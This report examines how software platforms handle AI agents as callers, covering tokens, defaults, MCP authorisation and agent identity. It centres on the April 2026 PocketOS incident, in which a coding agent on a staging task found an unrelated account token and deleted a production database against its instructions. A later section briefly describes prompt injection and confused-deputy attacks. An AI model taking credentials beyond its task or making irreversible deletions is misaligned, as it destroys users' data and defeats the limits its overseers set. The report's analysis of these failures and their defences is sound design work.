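# Designing software platforms for AI agents as users: access, defaults, documentation and supervision

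## AI agents as users of software platforms

A software platform is a service that other people's programs run on or draw from, such as a cloud provider that rents out servers and databases, a host for websites, or a store for source code. Developers have long used these platforms either by clicking through a website or by writing a script that sends the same commands every time it runs. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began to account for a large part of the activity on some platforms. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next action towards a task. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses almost the same definition, "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

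An AI agent working on software may create a database, change a server's settings, publish a new version of a website, or delete any of these. Most platforms were designed before such agents existed, and platform developers disagree about how much has to change.

### The loop, the routes and the token

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, runs its actions and applies permission rules. At each turn, the harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies one action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a request to an outside service. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it and adds the result to the record. The result may be a list of databases, a page of log lines or an error message. This cycle repeats until the model gives a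 final answer instead of a tool call, or the harness stops the run.

An agent therefore relies only on the model's training and that record. If neither shows that a database holds live customer orders, that fact does not affect the agent's next decision. An error message can always affect it, because the harness returns the message to the model as input.

Agents can use a platform in four ways. An agent can use the web interface through a browser, reading the page or screenshots of it and sending clicks and keystrokes. This is slow and may break when the layout changes. It can also send requests to the API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. It can type commands into the platform's command-line tool, which usually turns them into API requests. Finally, it can use MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for offering tools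 to agents. The service publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes, and the harness gives the list to the model.

In *Agentic Infrastructure*, the web host Vercel argues that having to click through a console to deploy code breaks the agent's loop. It steers agents to its API, command-line tool, MCP servers and integration with the version-control system git, which lets Vercel publish code automatically. The choice among these routes also affects cost. In an account of its 2026 conferences, Vercel (2026) reports that Brandon Bloom of the finance company Brex gave an expense-audit agent only a command shell. The agent could then manage what entered its context (the text the model works from), which tool responses had previously flooded, and Brex cut both tool calls and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 75%. The figure covers one company's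 agent and was presented at a vendor's event, but a reduction makes sense because the model has to read whatever its tools return.

However a caller reaches the platform, it has to prove that it may act. Programs normally do this with a token, a secret string sent with each request. The platform looks up the token's account and scope (the resources and actions it permits), then carries out or refuses the request. A token works for whoever holds it, so it does not show whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request unless the platform gives agents their own identity, for instance through a service account, which belongs to a program.

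Most teams also keep at least two versions of their system. Production is the live version that customers use, and staging is a copy where developers try changes first. The two are deliberately similar, and often only a name, an identifier or a line in a settings file distinguishes them. A command that is harmless in staging may destroy a company's records if it is run in production.

### One delete request, three callers

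If an ordinary API receives the request `DELETE /databases/db-4821` with a valid token whose scope covers deletion, it will carry out the request regardless of who sent it.

A request to delete a database may have come from an engineer, a deployment script or an AI agent. An engineer using the dashboard may have seen the name "orders-staging" beside the button and remembered that her team had finished with that copy. She had to type the name into a warning box before the page would send the request. A script may have sent it because its author decided months ago that every test run should end by deleting its temporary database. An agent may have sent it after a developer asked it to repair a failing staging deployment. The agent read some logs, concluded that the database was damaged, found an identifier in a settings file, and chose to delete the database and build a new one. The warning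 box is part of the web page, so a caller that uses the API directly doesn't see it.

| | Person at a dashboard | Fixed deployment script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller knows | Names and warnings on the page, plus office knowledge that nobody wrote down | Only the values and rules that its author supplied | The task, whatever it has read during the run, and general patterns from training |
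| How predictable it is | Variable, though most people hesitate over a deletion | The same inputs lead to the same requests | The same task can lead to different requests on different runs |
| How fast it acts | Seconds or minutes per action, with breaks | As fast as the platform answers | Often seconds between tool calls, without breaks, and in many copies at once |
| What it does after an error | Stops, rereads, perhaps asks a colleague | Stops, or retries as its author laid down | Reads the message and usually tries something else |

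As the agent's column shows, an agent improvises like a person, but it uses interfaces whose makers mostly expected scripts, and it lacks the knowledge of the workplace that keeps a person out of trouble.

At least one study, Microsoft (2026), has measured how predictably an agent behaves. It tested a coding agent first against GitHub, the code-hosting service, and then against a stand-in on the local machine. The swap made no difference when the task told the agent to push its work (send it to the shared copy of the code). But the agent pushed without being asked 11 percentage points less often against the stand-in. A script pushes only if it contains the push command, whereas a detail of the surroundings changed how often this agent pushed unasked.

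The evidence on errors is weaker. Andreas Påhlsson-Notini, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2026), complains that agents faced with hard constraints "start negotiating with reality", but this is one person's opinion, with no figures for how often it happens. Still, the loop makes the behaviour easy to understand. The model receives a refusal from the platform as text, and unless it gives up or the harness steps in, its next output is another attempt at the task, perhaps by another route or with another access token.

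A single agent has to wait for its model between turns, which limits how often it can call a service. Some descriptions overstate this rate. The API-tool company Postman, for example, writes of agents that call a service thousands of times per second, which fits a large fleet of agents or a script that an agent has written and started.

Treating an agent as a user means treating it as a caller that chooses its own requests, which nobody may have reviewed before they arrive. The agent is not necessarily a customer in its own right. Sean Roberts (2025), in *AX*, describes agents as delegates whose work extends the authority of the person who sent them. On that view, the platform still deals with the person or company behind the token.

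### How much of the traffic is agents

Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* reported that coding agents started over 30% of deployments (a deployment puts a version of an application onto running servers). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 75% of those. By June 2026, Vercel put the agents' share of deployments at more than half, up from under 3% six months earlier.

Agents create an even higher share of new databases. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on records from Neon, a database service that Databricks bought. The share of Neon's new databases created by agents rose from 0.1% in October 2023 to 80% two years later. For branches, which are quick working copies of a database for tests and experiments, the share rose from 0.1% to 97%.

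Both companies sell infrastructure for agents, and both count events. An agent can deploy a preview, check it, change a line and deploy again, where a person might have deployed once, and a throwaway database for a prototype counts the same as one that runs a shop. The figures are therefore good evidence that agents now send much of the traffic, but poor evidence of how much of the finished or valuable work they do. A count from outside the platforms is far lower. Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub (proposals to change a project's code) and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them, in data as of 1 December 2026. The true share may well be higher, because the count misses agents that leave no public sign.

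API designers were slower to move, at least in 2025. Postman surveyed more than 5,700 developers, architects and executives for its *2025 State of the API Report* (2025). Of the developers, 89% used generative AI in their work, but only 24% designed APIs with agents in mind. That 24% includes 13% who designed equally for people and agents, 7% who designed mainly for agents or other machine use, and 5% who were moving from designing for people to designing for agents (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). Another 16% had not considered agents as callers. Postman describes the remaining 60% or so as designing for humans only, but the answer they chose was "Human developers/applications", so many of their APIs presumably serve programs already.

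In the survey's best-known security finding, half of the developers (50.8% in the press release from Postman (2025), 51% in the report) worried about "unauthorized or excessive API calls from AI agents". That wording also covers developers who fear only a flood of permitted requests and the resulting bill, though people often shorten it to a fear of unauthorised access. Nearly as many worried that AI systems would see sensitive data they should not (49%) or would share or leak API credentials (46%). MCP was then nine months old by Postman's count, and 10% of respondents used it regularly while 31% had never heard of it. The survey predates the jump in Vercel's numbers, and these shares have probably changed since.

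### "Agent experience"

Design with AI agents in mind is usually called agent experience (AX), on the model of user experience (UX) and developer experience (DX). The term comes from Mathias Biilmann, chief executive and co-founder of Netlify, which hosts websites and web applications. He told CMS Critic that he thought of it at the start of 2025, when Netlify had been working on the matter for a while without a word for it, and his essay *Introducing AX* followed that January. Netlify's *Agent Experience* page defines AX as the holistic experience that AI agents have as users of a product or platform. In practice, this depends on whether an agent can discover what a service does, call it reliably and recover when something goes wrong.

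Biilmann's claim was commercial from the start. Nielsen's *AX, DX, UX* quotes him arguing that too many companies add shallow AI features or build yet another agent of their own, when they would gain more by helping customers' favourite agents get more out of the existing product. He predicts that software an automated agent cannot use will come to feel less powerful and more burdensome.

Netlify has a commercial interest in the prediction because it sells the hosting to which agents deploy, and a product called Agent Runners that gives them a live environment to work in. In July 2026 Netlify (2026) opened netlify.ai, an entry site only for agents, so that a person can tell an agent to fetch the address and then build and publish something. The No Hacks podcast page *Every Website Already Has An Agent Experience And Most Are Bad* recounts that Biilmann also coined "Jamstack" in 2015, for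 the style of web architecture that Netlify was then selling. These interests don't make him wrong, and the term "agent experience" has spread to companies that sell other things, including Microsoft, which published an "Agent Experience (AX) Practitioner Playbook" in October 2026. Netlify has also tried to make the idea measurable with AXIS, an open-source program that runs real agents through set scenarios on a service and scores the result.

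### Do agents need a design of their own?

The case for designing separately for agents depends on four premises: agents send a large share of requests, they behave differently from the callers designers planned for, changing the platform will change what they do, and platforms that ignore them will lose business.

Vercel's and Neon's records support the claim about agents' share of activity on platforms that developers use to build and test software. They provide little evidence about other kinds of platforms, such as payroll services.

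The claim about behaviour is the strongest of the four, because it follows from how the loop works and does not depend on any vendor's count. Older safeguards often assume a particular kind of caller. Databricks observes that conventional transaction databases developed around predictable transactions, infrequent schema changes and manual set-up. Postman similarly describes security models that assumed developers would follow the documentation and make a few dozen calls a day.

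It is much less certain that design changes alter agents' behaviour. A July post by Microsoft (2026) on testing agent-experience changes before release warns that most changes people expect to improve agent behaviour do not, based on the team's experience of trying a dozen such ideas. Designing for agent experience can still be worthwhile, but this is a strong reason not to rely on intuition or a checklist.

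The claim about lost business relies mainly on statements from companies that benefit if others believe it. Vercel, for example, tells its customers that a harness will answer "Vercel" when asked where to deploy. Agents plausibly influence some choices of supplier, but a claim made at a product launch does not show how many.

One objection to all this is that a clear, strict API already serves every caller. Ivan Zhao, chief executive of the software company Notion, made a similar point at Vercel's New York event when he said that a great tool for developers is also a great tool for agents. Published advice mostly supports him. Postman recommends that "agent-ready" APIs have machine-readable descriptions of each request, consistent names, typed errors, thorough documentation and sensible rate limits, and says these practices help both humans and machines. One of Netlify's changes for agents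 would also have helped people writing scripts ten years ago. According to the software company Tessl, Netlify provided a clean API endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) for every action, so that agents would not need hacks.

The objection holds for malformed requests and expired tokens, which a strict API rejects from anybody. But a strict API would still carry out a request that is well formed, authorised and mistaken, as the agent's deletion would be if db-4821 turned out to be a production database. A person who deletes a database through the dashboard has seen the warning, and whoever wrote a deletion script has thought about the deletion in advance. When an agent sends the request, it is quite possible that nobody has thought about that particular deletion.

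A defender of the plain API can answer that deletions should then be reversible, and access tokens narrow in scope, for every caller. That seems right, and it would protect people and scripts too. But a defender who says this concedes that agents change what a good API has to do, because the platform now has to provide protections that used to come from the web page or the caller's own judgement. Whether agents also need their own interfaces and documentation is still disputed and needs testing.

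The designers of a platform have to decide on access, defaults, documentation and supervision. Access concerns whose authority an agent acts on and which resources that authority covers. Defaults determine what a request does when nobody has chosen a setting, which matters most when the request deletes something. Documentation is whatever the agent can read about the platform before and during the work, including error messages. Supervision concerns who or what checks an action before it runs, and who reviews the result.

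## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted a production database belonging to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent's delete request was much like the one for db-4821. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud host. Both companies published accounts of what happened, and Railway's forum and manuals show how the platform worked before and after the deletion.

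### From a staging task to a lost database

Most of the details come from a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk where a Railway database keeps its data.

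To do that it needed a token. It went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent then used curl, a program that sends web requests from a command line, to send one instruction to Railway's API:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production data. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

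The instruction contains a volume ID but no environment, and neither company explains why a repair in staging used the ID of a production volume. Perhaps staging and production shared an ID. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published earlier by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, includes some of the company's deletion code. The code looks up a volume by both its ID and its environment, which suggests that one ID can cover several environments.

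Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

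The deletion happened on 24 April, though several reports confuse the dates. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he gave 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database also uses 24 April. Claw Times gives 25 April, the day of Crane's post. It also says that recovery took 30 hours, but that is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote.

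### Whether the backups were gone

Crane reported that the deletion had destroyed every backup of the volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He had good reason to believe the backups were gone, since Railway's manual said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Railway's post-incident report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data. According to the report, customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not they do. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record along with the records that depend on it, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard.

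The accounts are compatible if Crane described what he could see on Saturday and Railway described what it later found, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway restored. Railway's fix was to delay the deletion of backups too, which suggests that the request had done more than hide them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, still gives the original account, in which the agent deleted all backups.

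### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked the volume ID or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A model answers a question like Crane's by producing text that fits the conversation, which here included a set of rules, a deleted database and a request for an explanation. The reply can correctly repeat facts from the record, such as the command, but it does not report the computation that led to the deletion. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, also advised treating the details with caution because the chatbot had supplied some of them. A log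 of the run would show what the agent had read before it acted, but Crane's post reproduces only the command and the reply.

The reply is more useful as a guide to the agent's instructions. It quotes a rule against running destructive git commands, such as overwriting the shared copy of the code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the rule applied only by analogy. Crane says the project's own configuration also contained explicit safety rules. All of these rules were text given to the model, which cannot by itself block a request.

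### The token and the missing delay

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway's API:

- An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, in every workspace (the area a team shares).
- A workspace token reaches everything in one workspace.
- A project token can reach as little as one environment of one project, such as its staging copy.
- OAuth, a standard for sign-in and permissions, lets a user approve specific access for an outside application in the browser, so that nobody has to copy a token by hand.

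Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Railway had already described this problem in January, when it launched OAuth sign-in. It wrote of users creating a token for another service and hoping "they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026).

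Crane had claimed that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments, because project tokens could be limited to one. He seems to have been right about operations, since Railway's *Public API* documentation does not separate permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume. The token was for managing domains, presumably those of the live service, so the narrowest suitable choice would have been a project token for production, which might still have allowed the deletion. Customers had asked for finer control before the incident. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, one of them wanted a read-only token for using Railway's command-line tool with AI agents.

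Railway also found that deleting a volume worked differently in the dashboard and through the API. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, the server also allowed only admins to make destructive changes, asked for a two-factor code if the account used one, and emailed the admins about the pending deletion. The API deleted the volume immediately.

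People at Railway already knew about this. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used `volumeDelete` to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API bypasses the dashboard's safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so the flaw could evidently harm human users too. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, and anyone who read the thread would have assumed that Railway could not restore a volume deleted this way.

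### What Railway changed and what it promised

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions made through the API now wait 48 hours. Engineers call this a soft delete. Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. In November 2026, however, Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Either the page is out of date or the backups are still deleted when the delay ends.

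A forum thread from August shows the delay working. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) described trying to remove a leftover volume through the API, the dashboard and the command-line tool. Each reported success, but the volume stayed on the list, so the customer kept trying. Railway's support bot answered that one of the attempts had worked, that the volume would disappear after 48 hours and that nobody could shorten the wait. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and giving the deletion date in the response to a deletion request would probably prevent it.

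Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message or email to a person. Railway's published changes do not include such a confirmation. Its command-line tool has a confirmation step for deleting a volume, but the documentation lists a flag that skips it.

Railway only made promises about tokens. Abdelwahab wrote that the company would review how users create them, and that tokens should have scopes that match the task. In late November 2026, the API documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens plus OAuth, with no way to restrict a manually created token to certain operations. In its sign-in instructions, Railway advises agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job, which is good advice, but they still have the same tokens to choose from.

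Railway's newer controls do not fix the problem either. In August, Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026) announced a way for large customers to limit which projects each person can access. These limits do not apply to workspace tokens, which Railway's *Access groups* manual tells customers to treat as equivalent to admin access. Railway's *Guardrails* page describes three policies that a company can impose on its staff, and none of them restricts deletion.

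OAuth comes closest to what Crane wanted. The user chooses which projects an application can access, the application can request view-only access, and its access tokens expire after an hour. Railway's MCP server uses OAuth and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent connected to it could still call the API directly if it had access to a file containing a token, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding from the server's design that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

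### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands but had failed before. One example was a critical bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Cursor markets Plan Mode as limiting an agent to read-only operations until it gets approval. Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could tell him to use a better one, and he left the model's share of responsibility for a later post. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were built into the platform and affected every customer with production data there.

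The charge against Cursor is hard to assess. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command or whether PocketOS had turned off approval requests. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab wrote that the API had treated the request like any other authenticated call and that the agent had decided on the deletion by itself, but he also admitted that the token page was confusing and that the API had no delay before deletion. The missing delay seems to me the best-founded complaint, because Railway had already decided that customers need time to undo a deletion, had built the mechanism, and knew that the API skipped it.

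Other commentators blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly made that decision, though leaving a powerful token in a file that an agent can read has the same effect. In a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user thought other customers would be fine as long as they kept their production key out of "a random file". Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is a fair defence of storing the token, but it doesn't explain why PocketOS, whose customers depended on its database, had no usable copy of its own less than three months old.

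Any of several design choices could have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse:

| Link in the chain | Design choice that would have broken it | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responded to a credential mismatch by deciding to delete a volume | A harness that stops the run and asks a person when credentials fail | PocketOS relied on written rules |
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens out of files the agent can read | Railway's MCP server needed no token on disk, but this token was already there |
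| A token made for managing domains could delete volumes | Tokens limited to particular operations | Not available for hand-made tokens, and still missing from the documentation in November |
| A task in staging reached production | Giving the agent access only to staging | Project tokens allowed this, but the agent found a broader token |
| The request gave a volume ID and no environment | An API that requires the environment and rejects a mismatch | `volumeDelete` accepted the ID alone |
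| The harness ran the command | A person's approval before any deletion outside the code repository | Crane does not say whether Cursor asked for approval |
| The API deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion | Dashboard only; Railway extended it to the API after the incident |
| The volume's backups became unavailable with it | Recent backups that deleting the volume cannot affect | Railway held off-site copies, but Crane could not restore them himself |

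## Agent identity and delegated authority

When the PocketOS agent sent its delete request, Railway's API checked who the caller was (authentication) and what that caller was allowed to do (authorisation). The token belonged to Jer Crane's account, which had permission to delete the volume, so the request passed both checks. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a third requirement, auditability, which lets everyone involved confirm that nobody has altered the credentials and claims behind an action. In this case, even an unaltered record would have named Crane's account but not the agent.

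### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose an engineer, Ana, asks an agent to repair a staging deployment, and the agent deletes the database db-4821. Her company's ability to reconstruct what happened depends on the identity the agent used to call the platform.

| | The agent uses Ana's credentials | The agent runs as a service account | The agent has its own identity and acts for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
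| Log entry | `ana deleted db-4821` | `deploy-bot deleted db-4821` | `repair-agent, for ana, deleted db-4821` |
| What the company can revoke | Ana's token or session, which also stops anything else that relies on it | The account's credential, which stops every job that shares it | Ana's grant to this agent, without touching her login or other agents |
| Who answers for the deletion | Ana, who may not have known about it | The account's owner, if anyone recorded one | Ana for delegating the task, and the agent's owner for how it behaves |

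An agent can use a person's credentials without any setup. A coding agent on a laptop often runs commands under the developer's account and can use whatever she is signed in to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objected to shared credentials in August 2026, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Sharing makes it hard to establish who carried out an operation, which can cause legal problems with payments or medical records. The agent also gets all of the person's permissions, including those she uses rarely and with care.

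A service account gives software its own identity, separate from any employee's. This suits a nightly backup script, because an auditor can read the script and see what it will do with its permissions. With an agent, nobody can tell in advance what it will do next, and the log doesn't show whose request led to each action.

Auth0, which sells identity software, argues in *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) that agents need a category of their own. According to the company, an agent differs from a user because it runs continuously without a person's judgement, and from a service account because its actions depend on a model reading text that may be hostile. Auth0 wants each agent to have its own directory entry, permissions separate from any user's, and a log that records the agent as the actor and the user as the subject.

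The distinction is sound, but Auth0's main example doesn't support it well. Railway already offered OAuth and narrower tokens at the time, though Auth0 says that PocketOS's identity layer could only treat the agent as a user or a backend service. Giving the agent its own identity also wouldn't have stopped it from using Crane's token. Delegation adds little security while an agent can still reach stronger credentials, and preventing that requires sandboxes and narrow scopes.

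A company could get much of the benefit by creating a separate service account for each agent, with few permissions and a named owner. That may be enough for an agent that does one job for one team. It works badly for an assistant that serves five hundred employees, because the account needs access to everything any of them may see, and the platform cannot identify which employee is asking. Delegation solves that problem by passing the employee's identity to the platform along with the agent's.

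### A delegated request, from consent to revocation

OAuth, the standard that Railway uses for sign-in, already handles delegation between applications. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. With an agent in the calendar's place, Ana's repair task could run as follows:

1. The harness opens a page on the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. Ana signs in there, so the agent never sees her password. The page names the agent and the access it wants, which is to read staging logs and restart staging services. She approves.
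2. The authorisation server issues an access token that lasts ten minutes and names both parties.
3. The harness attaches the token to each request. The platform checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this platform, and that its scope covers the action. It carries out a request to read the logs and refuses a request to delete db-4821.
4. Ana withdraws her consent when the work is done, and the authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent.

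In simplified form, the token contains:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" },
  "aud": "database-platform",
  "scope": "staging-logs:read staging-services:restart",
  "exp": "14:10"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the actor. The actor field comes from Token Exchange, an OAuth extension that lets a program trade one token for another with a narrower purpose. Plain OAuth does not require the field.

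Vendors tend to overlook that an agent's existing token may keep working after its access is revoked, until the token expires, unless the platform checks every request with the authorisation server. Auth0 regrets that nobody at PocketOS could suspend the agent's write access to the database for ten minutes. But the deletion took nine seconds, so only a narrower scope could have prevented it, although revoking access can still prevent later mistakes.

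Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that OAuth records a person's consent once, though the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. For risky actions, Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) recommends asking the person again on a separate device. The person's phone shows the exact action, such as a $2,000 refund to a named customer, and the agent gets a token for that action only if the person approves. This is close to the confirmation that Crane wanted from Railway.

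### How MCP handles authorisation

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, so MCP's rules affect many agents. The current rules date from July 2026 and build on OAuth.

Dissanayaka describes a desktop assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company file store it has never contacted. The assistant first sends a request without a token. The file store rejects it with a response that points to a document listing the authorisation servers the store trusts. The assistant identifies itself to one of these servers with a web address that describes the application, and the user consents in a browser. When the assistant requests a token, it must name the file store as the place where it will use the token.

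Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires each server to reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue for it, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen token. If an assistant using a file store later tries something outside its token's scope, the file store should return an error that names the missing permission. The assistant can then ask the user for that permission, which the specification calls step-up authorisation.

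The July revision mostly tightened existing rules. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes as established OAuth practice applied to agents. One change requires the assistant to check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response includes a server identifier. This prevents a malicious server from passing off its response as another server's.

A platform that adopts these rules still has to decide how to apply least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its task requires. Under the specification, when a server does not specify which permissions an action needs, the client should request every permission in the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but whether it is depends on whoever wrote the server. A client that later needs another permission should request it together with its earlier ones, so its access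 tends to grow during a long task.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Under the specification, servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Such a credential may be a long-lived key like the one the PocketOS agent found.

MCP also leaves the contents of the token to the authorisation server. Dissanayaka explains that the web address identifies the client application but does not authenticate a particular running agent. The security company Tigera complained in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that the release candidate still left agent identity, delegation and audit outside the specification. Tigera has a commercial interest in this problem, but the published rules support its complaint. A server that follows them exactly may still be unable to identify which of Ana's four running agents sent a request.

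The Enterprise-Managed Auth extension lets a company's sign-in system control which MCP servers its employees' agents can use. Parecki (2026) reports a beta programme for it in Claude and the identity service Okta.

### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks a program into using authority that the program has and they lack. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes in detail how MCP servers that connect agents to another company's API are vulnerable to a version of this attack.

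Suppose an MCP server connects many agents to a calendar service and uses the same client ID, which identifies the server to the calendar service, for all of them. Ana approves access once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives his own web address as the place to send authorisation codes, and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the calendar service sees the cookie, recognises the client ID and skips the consent page. The MCP server then sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that gives him access to Ana's calendar.

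The server acted with permission that Ana had given for a different client. MCP therefore requires these servers to record which clients each user has approved, to show a consent page for every new one, and to accept only the exact return address that the client registered.

A server can cause similar confusion by passing a caller's token on to the next service, which may then trust the request for the wrong reasons. That service may also log the request under the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. MCP forbids passing tokens on like this and requires a server that calls another service to obtain its own token.

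An agent can also be the confused deputy. In a prompt injection attack, a web page might contain hidden instructions to send Ana's files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the stranger has used Ana's authority. Better identity can limit what the agent is able to give away, but it does not prevent the attack, because the token is genuine and the log correctly names Ana and her agent. In the PocketOS failure, by contrast, no outsider steered the agent, which misused its authority by mistake.

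### Signed delegation and agent IDs

South and colleagues propose a fuller version of Ana's token. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that tells a service who the user is, and uses three tokens. The first identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, authorises the agent to act for the person. The person signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two so a service can verify the whole arrangement. The delegation token should also state when the authority expires or where to check whether the person has revoked it.

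A token still needs a scope, and people usually describe tasks in ordinary language. South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They suggest that a model translate a sentence such as "use the project Alpha folders, but keep out of anything financial" into exact rules about folders, which the person reviews before they take effect. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so an agent that misreads its task or follows an injected instruction cannot open folders the rules exclude.

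The translation is the weak point because, as South and colleagues acknowledge, reviewers may miss subtle errors, especially in long policies, and an attacker could try to influence the translating model. Under their design, people also have to sign in repeatedly for different services, and the identity provider can track an agent's activity across them. The paper presents a design and some use cases but doesn't test whether people would review the rules properly.

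*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need systems around them as well as training to behave well, just as drivers need traffic lights and number plates as well as training. The equivalent of a number plate would be an agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. The ID could link to the person or company behind the agent without making their name public, perhaps through an intermediary that reveals it only when there is good reason. It could also carry certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

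Certificates can be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy company TRUSTe, which often failed to do the checks it claimed to do, and research finding that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. IDs also create privacy risks, since attackers could use a leaked activity log to identify agents worth targeting. The largest obstacle is adoption, because an ID is useful only where other services recognise it. Chan and colleagues note that ways to undo an agent's actions are useful immediately, even if only one platform offers them. A platform with limited engineering time therefore has a good reason to build the undo function first.

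Neither proposal settles who is legally responsible. South and colleagues argue that signed delegation would at least give courts evidence of what a person authorised, so courts would rely less on what an agent appeared entitled to do. They cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They use this distinction to promote a legal registry they designed, but the distinction is valid without the registry.

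### NIST guidance and IETF drafts

NIST has so far published questions and principles on agent identity. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, an agent should have an accountable identity that is distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

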